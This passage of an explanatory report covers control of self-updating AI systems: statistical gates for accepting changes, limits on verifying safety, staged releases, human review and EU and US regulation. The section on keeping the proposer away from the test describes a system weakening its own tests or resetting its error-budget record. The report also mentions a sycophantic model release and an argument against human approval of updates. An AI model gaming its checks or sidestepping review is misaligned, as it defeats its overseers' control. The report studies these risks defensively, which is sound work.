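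The betting gate accepted almost no useless edits, but its strictness also limited its gains. In a test with one real improvement worth about 18 points, it gained 14, while the simple rule gained all 18.

An average score can also hide regressions. If an update fixes ten tasks and breaks eight, the score rises, but people who relied on those eight are worse off. *SAGE* (2026) presents a gate that compares the old and new versions task by task and adds a penalty for newly broken tasks. The gate lowered the rate of regressions in 19 of 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and made no difference in the other.

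### Errors add up over many updates

With a 5% limit per edit, up to five of every hundred useless edits still get through on average. Quality can also decline slowly if each new version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. Researchers who study medical software call this "bio-creep". In simulations from *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly under policies with no guaranteed error rate, while policies with a guarantee controlled it without blocking many useful updates. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such guarantees assume the data do not drift.

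*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the chance of error across all proposals. Under one of its schedules, the chance of wrongly accepting the k-th proposal is at most 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These limits never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change is at most 5%, however long the system runs. In one of the paper's simulations, a rule without such a limit, which adopted any change that did better on eight tasks, made at least one mistake in 76.5% of 40-round runs.

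Later proposals need stronger evidence, because their limits are stricter. By Wu and colleagues' formula, these numbers of test cases are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a real five-point improvement:

| Proposal | Test cases |
|---|---|
| First | 8,100 |
| Hundredth | 18,200 |
| Millionth | 37,000 |

More efficient tests may need fewer cases. The number of cases grows slowly, so an operator whose software can grade answers could manage this, but few operators could pay people to label 8,000 cases for every update.

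An accepted change can also alter the data the operator later uses to judge the system, as in the feedback loops described earlier. The gate in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) corrects for this and keeps the old version when the evidence is unclear.

### Can a gate stay safe forever?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can block harmful changes indefinitely while the system keeps improving. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts a harmful proposal at step n, and TPRₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

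Σ δₙ < ∞

Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first keeps the expected number of harmful acceptances finite, even over an endless run. The second rules out a gate that eventually rejects everything.

A gate that always passes 1% of harmful proposals fails the first condition. The chance that it passes at least one of the first 500 harmful proposals is over 99%. The gate has to become stricter over time to keep the sum finite. If δₙ is 1%/n², the sum is only about 1.6%, but by the hundredth step the gate may accept just one harmful proposal in a million.

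The two conditions conflict because safe and harmful proposals can look alike. Suppose a gate gives every proposal a risk score, and harmful ones score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. A stricter threshold then rejects more of both. If the scores follow two normal distributions whose averages are one standard deviation apart, the best possible gate performs as follows:

| Harmful proposals accepted | Safe proposals accepted |
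|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% |

Scrivens's main theorem makes three assumptions:

- δₙ is at most c/nᵖ, for some constant c and some p above 1.
- No set of measured features occurs only among safe proposals.
- The distributions of safe and harmful proposals stay the same, and their Rényi divergence (a measure of how much they differ) is finite for some order above p/(p − 1).

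Under these assumptions, Σ TPRₙ is finite, so the gate cannot meet both conditions. The proof shows that TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙᵝ, where C is a constant and β is below 1 but large enough that pβ exceeds 1. Both sides therefore have finite sums. The theorem does not cover limits that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), for which a gate might meet both conditions.

How much the result matters in practice depends on how well the tests separate safe from harmful changes. Scrivens also calculates how many safe changes the best possible gate can accept in a fixed number of steps. If the δₙ are allowed to add up to 1 over 500 steps, that gate can accept about 15 of 500 safe changes when the averages for safe and harmful changes are one standard deviation apart, and about 95 when they are two apart. At four standard deviations, the same formula gives about 435.

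More evidence about each proposal increases this separation. Wu and colleagues' gate can therefore keep accepting improvements of a given size while its total error stays finite, as long as it can run more and more tests.

In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), all 18 gates that learned to classify changes to a small robot controller failed. But most of them judged a change from the controller's parameters, which contained little usable information about whether it was safe. One gate accepted 37% of harmful changes and 42% of safe ones. Two other gates made no false acceptances when they could fully simulate the new controller. These results are good evidence against judging an update by its weights alone, but much weaker evidence against gates that run the new version.

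### Proving that a change is safe

Scrivens's constructive result replaces the estimate of risk with a proof of safety. Suppose a robot stays at least half a metre from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios, and moving the controller's parameters by one unit shifts the robot's path by at most 50 metres. Any change smaller than 0.01 units is then safe in those scenarios. In general, the safe radius is r = m/L, where m is the safety margin and L is the largest possible effect per unit of change. The gate accepts every change inside the "ball" of this radius and makes no false acceptances. When the system reaches the edge, the operator fully tests the current version and draws a new ball around it.

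In one experiment, this gate correctly accepted all 500 changes to a controller with 240 parameters. But the changes were about 30 times smaller than those in the classifier tests, and at that larger size the gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million. Chaining ten balls raised the controller's performance by 10.4%. In a harder test with obstacles, the gate wrongly accepted six changes in one of five runs, probably because the software had estimated L rather than proved a bound.

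Scrivens also had to estimate L for a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and the first safety test used only ten prompts. The full test used 50 prompts and rejected 20 of 49 versions, and the final model did not pass. The method is therefore far from proving that an update to a language model is safe.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to certify that a model keeps a chosen property, such as accuracy on an old task, as long as every weight stays within an allowed interval. The software calculates the worst result that any combination of permitted weights could produce. Suppose a fraud detector has a single weight w and flags a payment when w·x is above 1.5. If w may lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, a payment with x = 2 scores between 1.6 and 2.4, so every permitted version flags it. The software makes this calculation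 for a sample of old cases and searches for the widest intervals that preserve the required accuracy. An update can then come from any training method, and the software moves each weight outside its interval to the nearest allowed value.

The certificate covers only the chosen property, on cases like those in the sample. If the guaranteed accuracy is 90% on 1,000 random held-out cases, it is at least 86% on all such cases, with 95% confidence. The update may still be useless for the new task or change other behaviour. After concept drift, the certificate can be a hindrance because it preserves answers that have become wrong.

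The worst-case calculation also becomes looser in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested small networks or updated only the last layer of larger systems. In one test with handwritten digits, the restricted model reached 20% accuracy on its next task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the method had some data from that task in advance, so the approach is more promising when operators know roughly what the model will have to learn.

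### Keeping the proposer away from the test

None of these gates is reliable if the system can influence the test, because weakening a test may be easier than passing it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, warn that an agent that both proposes and accepts its changes falls into a self-confirming loop. Kongsilp's self-judging models, for example, got worse after learning from attempts they had approved themselves. Ren and colleagues recommend a separate evaluator. Its tests should change only by addition, and people should audit them.

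Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget out of the proposer's reach. If the system could reset the count in that record, it would get the generous 2.5% limit repeatedly.

If one copy of a model writes patches and another copy approves them, both may miss the same kind of security hole, because separating the roles doesn't make their errors independent. Real outcomes and tests that run the code are therefore better grounds for accepting a patch than approval from a similar model.

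### Shadow running, small releases and waiting

In shadow running, a new fraud detector scores live payments while the old one still makes the decisions. If the new detector would triple the number of alerts, the operator finds out before investigators have to deal with them. Chargebacks later show which detector was right about the payments that went through, but the declined ones have no outcome to check against.

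Shadow running works less well for a coding assistant. The programmer's second message responds to the old version's patch, so only the two versions' first replies can be compared. The new version also has to run its commands in a copy of the project.

Releasing a new version to a small share of users first shows how people react to it and limits the harm if it is faulty. If the assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and 1% go to the new version, a fault that affects 10% of its answers will affect about 100 answers a day instead of 10,000. A fault that affects one in a thousand answers will appear at least once in this small release on about 63% of days, though somebody still has to recognise it. The operator should assign whole users to a version, not single requests, because some faults depend on earlier parts of a session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*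 (2026) reports that the company paused limited internal use of a long-running model after failures its tests had missed.

Splitting users between versions gives misleading results when the users affect each other. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, when one version sends a driver to a passenger, the other version can no longer use that driver. Lyft therefore alternated between versions over time to test a self-updating matching system before releasing it, according to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper in favour of learning after deployment.

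Waiting helps when outcomes arrive slowly. A fraud detector's first results are fairly informative after a week to ten days. But Cursor can't delay its five-hour loop that long, because its training method needs reactions to the current version. One compromise is to run the fast loop with a small group of users and release one of its versions to everyone each week.

### What reviewers add, and what waiting for them costs

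Reviewers can judge trade-offs that no test covers, such as whether more accepted suggestions justify a pushier assistant, and can question whether the metric still represents the goal. They can read every line of a new prompt, but for a change to billions of weights they usually have to rely on test scores, summaries and examples.

A reviewer who reads 50 outputs has a 60% chance of missing a flaw that affects 1% of outputs. If a loop produces a new version every five hours, reviewing 50 outputs from each version at five minutes per output would take about 140 hours a week. Reviewers may also defer to good metrics, as OpenAI did when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Showing reviewers random outputs before the scores and letting a doubtful tester delay the release would probably help.

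Behdin and colleagues argue that waiting for people to update a model sacrifices performance. The world keeps changing through the system's own actions, outside events, new goals and situations absent from training, so a fixed model falls behind again after each retraining. Besides Cursor Tab, their main commercial example is Lyft, whose self-updating system enabled millions of additional rides a year and brought in over $30 million in extra annual revenue.

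They answer safety concerns by arguing that fixed models also degrade, sometimes dangerously, and that human intervention carries risks too. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version. They limit their argument to systems that receive a trustworthy reward signal.

Any delay for human review can do some harm, but the amount varies. In the hospital admission simulation described earlier, retraining every three months was no better than every six, so a week of review would have made very little difference. Lyft's new system did better than its predecessor, but the results don't show that skipping human approval caused the gain.

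Behdin and colleagues' argument is weakest on the reward signal. They count click-through rates and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback, but programmers can accept insecure code without noticing. The argument is strongest where the signal is close to the real goal, as with completed rides, and where one bad update can do only limited harm.

An operator can estimate whether review is worthwhile. Suppose each update to a fraud detector saves a bank €1,000 a day, and review delays it by five days, at a cost of €5,000. If one update in 50 would cause a loss of €500,000, and reviewers catch half of these harmful updates, review also saves €5,000 per update on average, so the bank breaks even, not counting the reviewers' pay. The delay is worthwhile if the possible losses are large enough, or reviewers catch enough harmful updates, to cover that pay as well.

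### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback stops a faulty version from making new decisions but doesn't reverse the old ones. The bank has still lost the money and annoyed the customers whose payments it declined. Insecure patches stay in customers' software until somebody finds and repairs them.

The faulty version also leaves behind outputs and user reactions that may enter the next round of training, much as OpenAI's reuse of model outputs reinforced the talk of goblins. If every record includes the version that produced it, the operator can exclude the affected records. This is much harder once several later models have trained on them.

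Restoring old weights doesn't delete an agent's memories. Ren and colleagues warn that a one-off attack can become permanent if the agent saves it in its memory or tools. The operator can restore an earlier copy of the memory, but this also removes useful notes written since. Wu and colleagues add that a system may not recover the resources it has spent or the opportunities it would have had on another path.

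A change to a system's prompt is easier to reverse than a change to its weights. Ren and colleagues point out that an operator can quickly restore an old prompt, whereas a fault in the weights is hard to trace. They suggest trying new behaviour in prompts, memory or tools first, and training it into the weights only once it has proved stable. Even then, training can discard rare but important ways of recovering from errors, so the operator should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

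### Which changes need a person

Human attention is scarce, so it should go to changes that are hard to reverse, reach many people or could do serious harm. For the two running examples, a sensible division might be:

| Change | Reversibility | Reach | Possible harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between three approved prompts | Easy | Many users | Low | Automatic |
| Note in one programmer's project memory | Fairly easy | One project | Usually low | Automatic, with an expiry date |
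| Note shared with all users | Harder, because other agents act on it | All users | Moderate or high | Human approval |
| Fraud threshold within set limits | Easy, but not the decisions it causes | All cardholders | Moderate | Automatic inside the limits |
| New weights | Easy to restore, but hard to clean up after | All users | High | Tests, small release, human approval |
| New permissions, such as deleting files | Easy to withdraw, but lost files may be gone | Every project it can access | High | Human approval |
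| Change to the reward, the tests or the gate | Hard, because it shapes every later version | All users | High | Human approval, always |

People can also approve a range of changes in advance, as regulators can with change plans for medical software. The limits should be relative to the last version a person approved, not yesterday's version. Otherwise, a fraud threshold allowed to rise by 1% a day could be 35% higher after a month, without any single change large enough to need review.

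## What regulators require of monitoring and of self-changing systems

The European Union's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices both let a company define a range of changes in advance, so that updates within that range need no new assessment. They differ in who checks the range, and the AI Act's version will not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

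The AI Act's main duties concern *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or judging creditworthiness, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and fewer on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

Neither of our running examples is high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, except when used to detect financial fraud, and does not mention ordinary programming. The same bank would come under the rules if it used a model to decide who gets a loan, so a credit model is a better example here.

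The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect that postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
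| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had come out.

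The postponement covers the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties. The articles on monitoring after sale and on incident reports are in another chapter and have formally applied since August 2026. In practice they do not yet bind anyone, because no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

Oddly, the rule for older systems lets a supplier that sells a credit model before December 2027 stay outside the high-risk rules if it leaves the design alone, however outdated the model becomes. If the supplier substantially redesigns the model to fix that problem, it has to comply in full. The amending law does not specify whether a model that keeps adjusting its own weights has changed its design.

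### What providers and deployers will have to do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, contains the duties that matter most for monitoring.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12). The logs have to help people spot risks, monitor the system and recognise changes that may require a new assessment. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). For most systems, the Act does not list which fields to record. An error log alone would hardly meet these aims, but the Act does not require a full trace with prompts and replies. Six months may be too short for a credit model, because it can take a year to learn whether a one-year loan is repaid.

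*Human oversight.* People must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it (Article 14). Deployers must assign this work to competent people. Article 14 covers the system's use and does not require anyone to approve each update.

If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs (Article 15(4)). A credit model that learns only from the applicants it accepted is a clear example. The wording fits systems that learn continuously better than models that engineers retrain once a year, although selective labels distort the data of both. The article does not prescribe a remedy, so approving a few applicants at random would probably help but is not required.

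*Monitoring after sale.* Providers must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. They must also study interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", according to the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 72*, and have a written monitoring plan. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for the plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. If the Commission publishes the guidance on that date, providers of credit models will have three months to apply it before the rules take effect.

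*Serious incidents.* The provider must tell the authorities about deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (Article 73). The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, according to the law firm CMS. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

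A gradual loss of accuracy would usually not count as a serious incident. If a credit model starts to reject 5% more applicants who would have repaid, the provider may have to correct the model but need not file an incident report unless the errors cause one of the listed harms, for example through unlawful discrimination. The reporting deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so how quickly a silent failure is found depends on the monitoring plan rather than on the deadlines.

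### When a change needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). Another company that makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. According to the official guide to EU product rules, from which the concept comes, companies need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

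Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr notes that they must also stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

Suppose a credit model's documentation provides for monthly retraining on the same kinds of data, with the default rate among accepted applicants kept below 4% and approval rates for men and women kept within two percentage points of their original values. A retrained model that meets these limits would probably need no new assessment. If the bank added social media posts as an input or used the model to screen tenants, the exception would no longer apply.

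Many ordinary changes are harder to classify. Schnurr gives the example of a recruitment system that a company retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the system's accuracy across demographic groups. In a variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. Whether either change counts as substantial depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing guidance on medical software does. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and all three would benefit from clearer rules.

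Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body for most uses on the high-risk list, including credit scoring. The company that wants to update its model freely is thus also the first to decide how much freedom is safe. An authority can challenge that decision later, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

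The definition also applies to one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, some patients may move from the high-risk to the low-risk class. The ward system will then sound the alarm later for them, although nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Article 72's duty to monitor interactions is more useful here than the rules on modification.

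### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI systems that read scans or predict illness. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise planned changes along with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. The final text covers AI software generally, whereas the draft covered only machine learning (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

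A plan has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the intended changes and their limits.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and which results count as a pass.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For example, a manufacturer might have a classifier that looks for a disease in photographs of the eye. To reduce false alarms, the manufacturer plans to retrain it on images from more hospitals, taken with the same camera. The protocol reserves 400 images of diseased eyes that engineers never use for training. A new version passes only if testing on these images shows with 95% confidence that it catches at least 88% of diseased eyes. The protocol also limits false alarms and requires separate checks for each age group.

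Suppose a retrained version catches 364 of the 400, or 91%. The lower confidence limit is just above 88%, so the manufacturer can release this version without a new submission if it passes the other tests. A version that catches 360, or 90%, fails because its lower limit is about 87%, and the manufacturer keeps the old version.

| Proposed change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Retraining within the plan, all tests passed | Release without a new submission |
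| Retraining within the plan, a test failed | No release |
| A camera the plan does not mention | Back to the ordinary rules, often a new submission |
| Detecting a second disease | New submission |

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions and several example scenarios. They also describe labelling and quality control duties that manufacturers must still meet after a plan is authorised.

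The guidance allows devices to install changes automatically. The manufacturer has to state in the plan whether software or people will implement each change, and whether all devices will get the same update or each will adapt to its own hospital. Local adaptation is much harder to test. If 200 hospitals each had their own version of the eye classifier and each version needed 400 local images of diseased eyes, the manufacturer would need 80,000 images instead of 400.

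The plan therefore permits automatic updating, but only with changes and tests that the FDA has already reviewed. This is a stronger check than a credit model's provider faces in Europe, because an outside body judges the limits before release. But it relies on the manufacturer to predict which changes will be useful. If a new kind of camera becomes popular a year later, a plan that does not mention it will not cover updates for it.

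### Measuring devices in use

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect, assess and reduce changes in their performance (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA said the request followed discussions at an advisory committee meeting in November 2024. The questions were basic, such as which measures to use, over what period, and when human experts should review results (Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

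The FDA's request for comment creates no duties, but it shows that the agency was still looking for good ways to measure devices in use almost ten months after it finalised its guidance on letting them change. The workshops behind NIST AI 800-4 had also found a lack of settled methods. Fenwick also describes how the FDA moved from an early idea of a separate route to market for adaptive algorithms to recommendations that cover a device's whole life, including continuous monitoring.

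### A model that updates every few hours

If a high-risk credit model updated itself every five hours, as Cursor's loop does for its coding model, some of the rules would fit it well, but others are written for versions that last long enough to assess. The last row covers the hypothetical case of the eye classifier updating just as often.

| Rule | How it fits updates every five hours |
|---|---|
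| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Well, if each record identifies the version |
| Human oversight (14) | Covers the model's decisions, not its updates |
| Feedback loops (15(4)) | Well, since it addresses systems that keep learning |
| Monitoring after sale (72) | Well, since it lasts for the system's lifetime |
| Serious incidents (73) | Applies, but the provider needs a copy of the faulty version |
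| New assessment (43(4)) | Poorly, unless the first assessment fixed the changes in advance |
| FDA change control plan | Possible in principle, but every version has to pass the agreed tests |

The bank must keep its logs for six months, during which the system would go through about 870 versions. If the logs did not show which version rejected an applicant, nobody could reconstruct the decision. After an incident, a provider must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the cause. A loop that overwrites its own weights could destroy evidence of the cause within hours, so the provider should save every version or at least be able to rebuild it.

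The rules on modification are the hardest to apply. No provider could carry out a new conformity assessment 34 times a week, so the model would depend on the exception for changes fixed in advance. The text suggests comparing each version with the limits in the first assessment rather than with the previous version, so a series of tiny changes could count as a substantial modification once together they exceeded those limits.

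But the provider also has to know when that happens. The two-point limit in the earlier example is easy to check because approval rates are available immediately, but the 4% limit on defaults is harder. With one-year loans, about 1,750 newer versions would have followed by the time a version's first borrowers had finished repaying. Until then, the provider could only estimate the default rate from early missed payments or other proxy signals. The provider would formally comply with the law, even though the most important limit had not been tested for the version in use.

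Test results for the eye classifier would arrive immediately, because experts have already labelled the reserved images. Frequent updates would still weaken the protocol, because errors add up, as with the automatic gates described earlier. If all 34 versions in a week had a true detection rate of exactly 88%, an average of one or two would pass by luck. Before the FDA authorised the device, the manufacturer would have to propose a plan for such a loop that included fresh test cases and a limit on errors across all updates.
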